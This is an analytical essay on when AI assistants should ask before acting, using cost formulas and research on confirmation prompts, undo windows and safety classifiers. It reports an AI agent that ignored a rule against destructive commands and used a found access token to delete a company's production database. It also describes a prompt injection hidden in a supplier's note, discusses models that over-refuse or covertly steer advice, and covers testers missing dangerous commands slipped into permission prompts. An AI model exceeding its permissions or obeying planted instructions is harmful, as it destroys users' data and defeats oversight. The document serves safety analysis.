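The same 20-minute form can stop one person from emptying her pension on impulse and stop another from paying for urgent repairs. By Thaler and Sunstein's definition, it is sludge only for the second person. Knowing the designer's intent doesn't help much in judging whether friction is sludge. When the Social Security Administration closed an office, it mostly saved on rent, but some people lost their benefits as a result. A gym that makes members cancel in person presumably wants to keep charging them, but a few may later be glad they kept going.

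The useful facts are who drops out and what they lose. An organisation can learn a good deal about both by giving the form to a randomly chosen half of applicants and comparing the two groups. It can also offer people who gave up the same thing without the form, much as the Australian researchers did when they contacted people who had not changed their choice. If seven in ten accept, the form was probably blocking people who still wanted to go ahead.

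The answers need careful interpretation. Someone with a lasting craving may make the same mistake by accepting again. A woman who needed her savings to avoid eviction may refuse because she has already lost her home, so the pension fund would have to ask how she managed without the money.

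## How an AI assistant could apply the test to a user's instructions

A pension fund has to give the same form to everybody who wants to withdraw money. An AI assistant that carries out tasks such as sending emails and sorting files can decide each time whether to add an extra step for the user. But it still can't tell which users are mistaken. A user who tells it to delete a folder of old photographs would type the same words even if she had named the wrong folder.

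The assistant could delete the folder, or move it to a bin from which she can restore it for 30 days. It could also ask her first, wait a while, advise her to keep the folder, or decline. Most of these options resemble consumer policies. The 30-day bin is like a right to cancel, asking first is like requiring a very short form, and waiting is like a compulsory cooling-off period. Declining is milder than a ban as long as she can delete the folder herself.

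### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the chance that the instruction is a mistake, L the loss if it is, and r the share of mistakes that a question would catch. The question costs the user c in time and attention, whether or not she is mistaken. Asking is worthwhile if

prL > c

Suppose 1% of such instructions are mistakes (p), each mistake costs $500 (L), a question catches half of the mistakes (r), and answering it costs 50 cents (c). Asking then saves $2.50 on average, which is more than the 50 cents it costs, so the assistant should ask. This is the cost-benefit test without running costs and firms' profits. A mistaken user gains B = rL − c on average and a deliberate one loses C = c, so pB − (1 − p)C equals prL − c.

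Now suppose the user can undo the deletion, and that undoing recovers a share u of the loss on average. A question only adds protection against what is left, so the assistant should ask if

pr(1 − u)L > c

If u is 95%, asking the user is worth 12.5 cents, so the assistant should delete the folder immediately and keep the undo option open. With undo, asking is worthwhile only if more than 4% of such instructions are mistakes, compared with 0.2% without it.

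The second formula assumes that a question catches the mistakes that undo misses as often as it catches any others. It may catch them less often, because someone who doesn't notice for 30 days that she named the wrong folder might also have approved the deletion without reading the question. But even if the question caught every mistake that undo missed, it would be worth only 25 cents.

### Which of the numbers are hard to know

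A developer can estimate c by timing people as they answer, but this omits the time a task waits for a reply, and the user is often busy with something else. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can keep searching for an answer instead of interrupting someone. In its example, the best policy is to ask at once if the penalty for submitting a question is 1.5 units or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. With the photographs, the assistant could first check whether the same files are in a backup. If they are, L is close to zero and it doesn't need to ask.

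An average can hide rare, large losses. Suppose 99 of every 100 wrongly deleted folders contain nothing of value, and the other holds the only pictures of a user's late father, which she values at $50,000. The average loss is $500 per folder. If only that folder is too big for the bin, undo saves 99% of the folders but none of the value, so u in the formula is zero.

The chance of a mistake is even harder to estimate, because counting restored folders misses the mistakes that users don't notice. The break-even value of p, which is c/(rL), also depends on how much the mistake would cost. It is 0.2% for the folder but 20% for a mistake that would cost $5. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes more generally that a fixed cut-off based only on probability is not guaranteed to be optimal.

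### Ambiguous requests

Researchers have tested similar rules on ambiguous requests, where the user knows what she wants and the assistant doesn't. *Value of Information* (2026) sets out the usual calculation. The assistant estimates how good its best action would be on average if it acted now, and how good its best action would be after each possible answer. It asks the question if the average improvement is larger than c. A question has no value if none of the answers would change what the assistant does, however unsure the assistant is.

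Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that works this way. They tested it on simulated cooking tasks in which the user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given a few examples of other users, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions. It also asked about a fifth as many questions as that model, and did about six points better than an assistant that always asked.

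In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct a wrong answer afterwards. Their assistant then asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall, as the undo formula suggests, while every other method they compared needed more. Giving a model more time to reason was no substitute. When they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, it asked for very few clarifications and seemed to spend the extra effort on its answer.

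A cruder rule can also do well. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gave assistants a fixed limit on interruptions per session. For the same expected demand on users' attention, these assistants scored 3 to 4 points higher than assistants that asked whenever a question would make them sufficiently more confident about what the user meant. This is evidence against asking in order to become more certain, but weaker evidence against the prL rule, which also considers the stakes.

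These simulated users had a definite intention and could state it if asked. A real user who has confused two folders may confidently confirm the deletion. To help her, the assistant has to tell her the facts she is mistaken about, for example that the folder holds 2,000 photographs and that no other copies exist. A question that includes such facts is likely to have a much higher r than "Are you sure?"

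### Inferring wishes from behaviour

Assistants also act on unstated wishes. One might reorder groceries or choose news based on what the user did before. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why this can fail even if the designer cares only about the user. They imagine a guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

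In their model, a person scrolling through a feed has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, there is a chance s that the reflective self still wants more. There is also a chance m that the item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness". If each item is worth v to the reflective self while she is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes is worth 1, then on average

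items viewed = 1/(1 − s) + m/(1 − m)

net benefit = (v − 1)/(1 − s) − m/(1 − m)

The first term in each line covers the time when she wants to be there, and the second covers the time when she has had enough but keeps scrolling. In the table, v is 2.

| Feed | s | m | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| A little harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
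| Much harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A designer who changes the feed and sees people view ten items instead of five can't tell whether they are twice as well off or have gained nothing. If the feed becomes any harder to stop than in the last row, the reflective self stops opening the app, and viewing falls from ten items to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a well-meaning outsider has the same problem. A browser plug-in that reorders the feed for the user's benefit, but learns only from her clicks, will also favour whatever keeps her scrolling. An AI assistant that did the same job with the same data would do so too.

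Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Bernheim objects when economists make this assumption about present bias. Kleinberg and colleagues don't treat every impulse as harmful, though, because some things that hook the impulsive self are also good for the reflective one, such as a salad bowl that the host keeps refilling.

Later studies have compared what people click with what they say they want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds according to their stated preferences. These feeds were less similar to an engagement-maximising feed than a random ordering was. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people tended to prefer a feed based on an interview about what they wanted over a baseline feed, although many preferred the baseline. Feeds that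 people specified by hand showed no clear advantage. So an assistant may learn more by talking to people than by giving them a page of settings. But interview answers can also depend on how the questions are framed, and people may overstate their interest in serious news.

Approval ratings can mislead too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for exchanges that might distort users' beliefs or in which users handed over moral judgments or personal decisions. Even the most common type of severe case occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received more approval than average. Yet some people who had sent personal messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things like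 "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues allow that the high ratings may partly reflect a genuine wish to defer to someone else. A developer who trained an assistant on ratings alone would be making the party host's mistake.

### What unambiguous choices would allow

A cautious assistant could act on its own initiative only where the user's choices all agree, as Bernheim and Rangel's P* requires. If Ruth picks an aisle seat on every flight, at any hour and however the website displays the seats, her assistant can book one without asking. If it also sets aside choices that rest on a misunderstanding, it can point out that the hotel she is booking is in the wrong Portland, still without needing a theory of what she really wants.

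The rule fails when Ruth contradicts herself even though she knows all the facts. Suppose that at 8 am she tells the assistant to keep her off a shopping site after 10 pm, and at 11 pm she tells it to let her in. P* doesn't rank the two outcomes, but the assistant can't leave the matter open as an economist can, because doing nothing keeps the block in place and so follows the morning instruction. Asking Ruth which instruction should count doesn't help, because her answer would probably also depend on the time of day.

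The assistant can at least check whether the two instructions really conflict. If Ruth has just learned that her son needs football boots by Thursday, the block wasn't meant to stop that purchase, and lifting it respects both instructions. If nothing has changed, the assistant has to choose which instruction to follow, or use a rule such as minimax regret that limits how bad a wrong choice can be. It would be better able to decide if it had asked Ruth at 8 am what to do when she changed her mind. She might have chosen a 15-minute delay, which would have inconvenienced her only slightly on a night when she had good reason to shop.

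### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how a model should use past conversations and stored memories to work out what someone wants.

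The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passages on paternalism. OpenAI sees a danger in models that follow instructions too literally or aim for immediate approval, and another in a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In OpenAI's example, a user might regret sending an angry email. The model may raise this and help her think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz adds that the model should check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection, and sums up OpenAI's position as warning people about a bad idea and then letting them go ahead.

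A numerical example shows what is lost under this position. Suppose Ruth tells her assistant at 11 pm to send an angry email to her landlord. If she is right to send it, sending it is worth $30 to her tonight or $25 tomorrow. If sending it is a mistake, it costs her $200. A question from the assistant costs her 50 cents and stops a quarter of mistakes, while holding the email overnight and then asking stops four-fifths of them. The table shows the average result for Ruth, assuming she doesn't send the email herself if the assistant declines.

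| What the assistant does | Chance of a mistake: 0.5% | 2% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it at once | $28.85 | $25.40 | −$16.00 | −$85.00 |
| Asks, then sends it if she confirms | $28.60 | $25.90 | −$6.50 | −$60.50 |
| Holds it overnight, then asks | $24.18 | $23.20 | $11.50 | −$8.00 |
| Declines | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Each option is best in one of the columns. Asking becomes better than sending at about 1%, holding becomes better than asking at just over 4%, and declining becomes best at about 38%. Under OpenAI's principle, the assistant may offer to hold Ruth's email but may not hold it if she has told it to send it, so at 20% she benefits from a night's sleep only if she accepts the offer.

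There are good reasons to accept that loss. At 20%, four out of five people whose emails the assistant held would have been right to send them. Ruth also can't see or challenge the assistant's estimate of p, and if p is really 2% rather than 20%, holding the email harms her. She can also paste the email into another program and send it anyway.

The principle helps less with the shopping site, because Ruth actually made both decisions, so the assistant wouldn't be predicting what she might decide. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. He also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. A model that relies on character has more room to treat the email and the shopping site differently, but its behavior is harder for a user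 to predict.

### Too compliant or too protective

Much of the research on how models give advice finds that they push back too little. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) suggests that safety training encourages models to validate and hedge by default. It cites work by Cheng and colleagues showing that models tend to protect users' good opinion of themselves and to affirm whichever side of a moral conflict a user presents, which would be little help to someone about to send an angry email.

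Compliance isn't always a fault, and deliberate choosers want it. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026), which introduces a compliance scale and applies it to twelve models, therefore distinguishes following the user from behaving as the developer intends. The two can differ because the developer's guidelines may call for refusing an instruction.

Excessive caution is harder to detect because someone with a good reason for a request may give up after two warnings and close the window, just as applicants for disability benefits disappear from the records when an office closes. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) notes that overly restrictive answers drive people away or lead them to look for ways around the restriction, while uncritical compliance abandons a duty of care. It criticises current methods for treating this as a choice between safety and autonomy, with little guidance on the options in between.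 Such options include undo windows, a single informative question and an offer to wait.

*Position* (2026) goes further and proposes training models to promote users' long-term well-being, including by pushing back. To limit the paternalism, it suggests letting users choose how much pushback they get, see a short reason for it, and override it. It acknowledges that defaults and labels would still steer people, and recommends auditing these too.

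### Why an assistant may be a better paternalist than a regulator, or a worse one

When a user makes a choice, an assistant can take a few seconds to ask what she thinks she is choosing, which a legislature cannot do. It may also know about her past choices, such as buying a convertible last spring and selling it in July. It can skip the question for someone who never deletes the wrong file, which removes most of the burden that a universal policy, such as a mandatory waiting period, places on careful people.

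But asking can influence the answer. According to *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), language models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) had people discuss someone else's dilemma with a language model before writing advice for that person, and found that the conversation temporarily shifted their values towards a more personal focus. If Ruth thinks again after talking to her assistant, the assistant may have partly caused her second thoughts, so an analyst couldn't treat them as neutral evidence of what she wants on reflection.

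An assistant also repeats its errors across many users. If 100 million people each answer one needless five-second question a day, together they lose about 139,000 hours daily. A bad adviser at one bank branch does limited damage, and another adviser may err in the opposite direction, but a model's wrong estimate of p affects everyone who uses it.

The company behind the assistant also has its own interests. Glaeser worried that it is cheaper to mislead a few officials than millions of shoppers, and here a few employees at one company set the policy for every user. The company may prefer that the assistant ask too many questions if a user who clicked "yes" can't blame the company afterwards, or too few if questions make the product seem slow. OpenAI also lets businesses that build products on its models direct how those products work, within limits it sets, and users' instructions are subject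 to both the businesses' rules and OpenAI's. A shop might have its assistant ask "Are you sure?" before a customer cancels an order but not before she places one.

An auditor could look for this without knowing which customers are mistaken. If a mistaken purchase and a mistaken cancellation are about equally likely and equally harmful, the threshold is the same for both, and the assistant should ask about them equally often. If it questions only the cancellations, the company is probably protecting its own revenue.

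## Confirmation prompts and undo windows in AI assistants

A *confirmation prompt* is a request that the user approve an action before the assistant takes it, and it only helps if she reads it. An *undo window* is a period in which she can fully reverse an action the assistant has already taken. Either can protect her from her own mistakes, such as naming the wrong folder to delete, and from the assistant's, such as deleting a folder she never mentioned. Most of the recent evidence is about the assistant's mistakes.

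### What makes an assistant ask

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on most of its subscription plans, so that a second model, called a classifier, checks risky actions instead of leaving this to the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that Claude can read and search files without this check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because programmers can reverse those edits with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which allows or blocks each action. The classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's proposed commands, but not Claude's explanations, which might lead it to allow something it shouldn't.

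In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). Claude lists the branches on a shared server and tries to delete them. The classifier blocks this because the request was vague, the deletion is permanent, and the user may have meant only the copies on her own computer. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks her. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking about each action.

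Anthropic announced in October 2026 that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, not just the programming one. According to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature that passes borderline actions to a separate reviewing agent.

Microsoft's prototype web assistant, described in *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), relies more on the user, who edits and accepts a plan before the assistant starts. Developers classify each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The assistant always asks for approval before uploading a file and never before scrolling down a page. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, since the button might be labelled "next" or "buy", so a language model decides whether approval is needed.

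The hosting company Railway uses both confirmation prompts and an undo window. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a customer who deletes a project from the company's dashboard has to confirm the deletion and then has 48 hours to undo it. Railway's own AI agent collects any destructive changes into a list for the customer to review before they take effect.

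### Approval as a reflex

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with. Participants who tried Magentic-UI often edited its plans to add their own preferences.

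Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and testers caught only six that it missed.

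The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss more than half. The classifier's 89% may overstate how well it works in practice, since the commands were obviously dangerous. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic said then that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The company also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions, since Claude can do more work without them.

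People approved prompts reflexively long before AI assistants existed. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier research in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. Felt and co-authors (2012) found that few people read or understood the permissions apps requested at installation. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people tend to accept consent requests that look like familiar boilerplate. But Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that the effectiveness of browser security warnings depends strongly on their design.

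Many users turn off prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed system commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. An earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, reported in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

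According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users interrupt the assistant more often. They may still be paying attention but have decided that watching for trouble works better than approving every step.

### How harmless prompts can reduce protection

Suppose an assistant takes ten risky actions a day, each with a 2% chance of being a mistake that costs $1,000. The expected loss is $200 a day. If the assistant asks the user to confirm each action and she catches 17% of the mistakes, the prompts save her $34 a day on average.

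Suppose the assistant also asks about 90 minor actions, each with a 1% chance of being a mistake that costs $20. At a catch rate of 17%, each extra prompt would save 3.4 cents on average. If the attention needed to read it is worth 2 cents, each one passes the ask-or-act test on its own. But the user now sees 100 prompts a day and reads them less carefully.

| Prompts per day | Expected loss from the actions they cover | Share of mistakes caught | Loss prevented |
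|---|---|---|---|
| 10, for risky actions only | $200 | 17% | $34.00 |
| 100, for all actions | $218 | 5% | $10.90 |

The 5% is pessimistic, because in Anthropic's experiment the catch rate only fell that low after 50 prompts. But the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The extra prompts reduce total protection if the average catch rate drops below 15.6%, since 15.6% of $218 is $34. In general, write H for the expected loss that the original prompts cover, D for the loss that the new ones cover, and r and r′ for the catch rates before and after. Adding the new prompts increases protection only if

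r′/r > H/(H + D)

When D is small compared with H, the right-hand side is close to 1, so even a slight drop in careful reading outweighs the benefit. The ask-or-act test leaves out this effect because it holds r fixed, just as judging disclosure rules one at a time leaves out information overload.

### Showing the user what will happen

As with the wrongly named folder, a prompt helps little unless it shows the facts that would reveal the mistake, which may come from several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the assistant into copying the full invoice data into a file. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so even an attentive user might approve.

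Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
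| The same facts, organised around the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around consequences seems to have helped further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

People probably paid unusually close attention in this study because half of the requests were unsafe. The best prompt would be a poor choice for everyday actions. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe and people behave as they did in the study, then for every 1,000 requests, replacing the short description with the consequences prompt would prevent about a third of an unsafe action, but users would refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend nearly five more hours deciding. Detailed prompts are easier to justify for rare, expensive steps such as large payments.

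Of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI, half thought it didn't need to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted it to ask before paying, subscribing or sending an email. Four wanted prompts to let them change the plan as well as approve or refuse the action. A user who wants a pizza but notices the wrong address could then correct it instead of refusing the order and going without the pizza.

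*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an AI assistant. According to Hossain and colleagues, it found that one layout helped people spot mistakes faster but also gave them false confidence. In the original Magentic-UI study by Mozannar and colleagues, one participant trusted the assistant's answer even after noticing that its aquarium prices came from an unofficial website.

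### Acting first and undoing later

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge what an assistant has done than what it proposes to do. In their example, tasting a cake is a better test than reading the recipe, though they accept that the reverse may be true of an audit report. Waiting for the result is safe only if a bad one can be undone or can't do much damage. They therefore built a system around undo and "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance what the assistant can reach. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the assistant access to her bank account.

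GoEX can undo an action in two ways. It can take a reverse action, such as deleting a Slack message that the assistant has just sent. A language model suggests the reverse action, and for databases and files, GoEX can first test it on a copy. GoEX can also keep the old version, for instance by holding database changes as provisional until the user accepts them. Keeping versions gives a firmer guarantee but uses more computing resources, while the model may suggest the wrong reverse action. Patil and colleagues also recommend that online services offer trial runs, so users can see what an action would change before it happens.

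Newer systems extend these ideas to long tasks. *POLAR* (2026) describes two. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these actions in reverse order if the task fails, and STRATUS has a separate agent that records completed actions and undoes them. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the files and the assistant's working context to an earlier checkpoint, but keeps a record of the failed attempt for the assistant to use when it tries again.

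Research on assistants that run continuously still rarely includes a way to undo an action. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works and found only 27 that did. Even fewer dealt with effects outside the system, such as payments.

### What undo cannot reach

Deleting a message doesn't make its readers forget it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, say that exact restoration is possible only if there is a full record of how things were before, there is authority to put them back, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A payment may fail the last condition even if the seller refunds it, because the user may have missed a cheaper ticket in the meantime.

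Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that assistants use to work with files, databases and online services. Of the 203 that can change something, they rated 115, or 57%, as irreversible. They made these provisional ratings with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, also with AI help, 67 moved towards irreversible and six moved the other way.

If assistants asked before every action that isn't easily reversible, users would again get too many prompts. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recordings of 1,209 ordinary tasks. It would have triggered 1,904 prompts and interrupted 85% of the tasks that the assistants had completed successfully. So an assistant can't decide when to ask based on reversibility alone.

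Even when an assistant can restore a file, doing so may destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an assistant changed one paragraph and then someone else changed another. Restoring the saved copy removed both changes. A program that merged the versions removed only the assistant's edit. When the assistant and the other person had changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

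The result can also depend on details that a user has no reason to know. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab containing an unsaved draft, Chromium and Firefox recovered text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered text from a rich-text editor.

Going back to a checkpoint can even repeat a mistake. If an assistant makes a payment and then crashes, restarting it from before the payment may lead it to pay again. *ACRFence* (2026) examined 12 major systems for building agents and found that none guaranteed each action would happen only once. It also cites a warning in Google's documentation for its own toolkit that rewinding doesn't reverse effects on outside services. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that the newest recovery systems make clearer what they can restore, but that someone still has to deal with anything that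 has already reached an outside service.

### Two cases of deleted data

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* says the agent was doing a routine task in a test version of the company's system when it hit a problem with login credentials. Despite a written rule against destructive commands, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway, which held the real customer data.

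Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It found an access token on the user's computer that gave it full control of the company's Railway account, and used the token to send a delete command directly to Railway's servers. The 48-hour undo window applied only to deletions from the dashboard, so Railway deleted the volume immediately. The backups seemed to be gone too. Another customer had lost a volume the same way on 13 April, and an employee said in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was permanent.

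According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, complained that there had been "No confirmation step". One of his suggestions was to make users type "DELETE". That might not have helped, because a prompt protects the user only if the assistant can't answer it, and the agent would have received this request and could have typed the word itself.

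PocketOS at first had to restore a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered all of the data and extended the 48-hour window to commands sent directly to its servers, according to Abdelwahab. The company had also kept separate disaster backups at another site.

In the second case, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026). He later recovered the files through Dropbox.

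Both victims got their data back from the company that stored it, not from the assistant. Undo is more dependable when the storage company provides it, because it works even if the assistant doesn't recognise that an action is risky. But the company has to provide undo for every method of deletion, or an assistant may use one that lacks it.

### Who pays, and for what

The safeguards differ in which mistakes they catch and who bears the cost.

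| Safeguard | Who pays | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Everyone who has to answer it | Mistakes by the user or the assistant, if the prompt reveals them | Mistakes that the user approves out of habit |
| Classifier | Users whose legitimate actions it blocks | Actions that go beyond the user's request | Mistakes in the request itself |
| Delay | People who need the result soon | Mistakes that the user notices before the action takes effect | Mistakes that she notices later |
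| Undo | The company that stores the copies, and people whose later work it overwrites | Changes to stored data that the user notices in time | Disclosures, payments and other effects on outsiders |

A classifier like the one in auto mode puts little burden on deliberate choosers. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 actions by its own staff, it wrongly blocked one in 250, and Claude usually just had to try another way. But because the classifier compares actions with what the user asked for, it is least useful when the request itself is the mistake. If a user clearly names the wrong folder, deleting it matches the instruction, so the user still needs an informative prompt or an undo window.

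How much harm a delay does depends on the action. When Railway schedules a deletion for 48 hours later, most customers lose nothing by waiting. Many emails would be useless if they were held that long, so the delay for messages has to be much shorter. A short delay lets people undo only the mistakes they notice almost immediately, such as a wrong recipient, and not the ones they regret the next morning.

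Undo windows can also be too short. Suppose someone checks a folder once a week and would notice any missing files then. If wrong deletions are spread evenly through the week, a 48-hour window will still be open for only two in seven (29%) when they check. A 30-day bin would let them recover all the files, but it would use more storage.

A longer window does burden some deliberate choosers. A woman who deletes medical records from a shared computer may want them gone at once, and every extra day gives somebody else a chance to restore them. The storage company could offer her immediate, permanent deletion, but it would have to make sure that only she could use it, for example by sending a code to her phone. Otherwise, an assistant would have the same shortcut that destroyed PocketOS's database.
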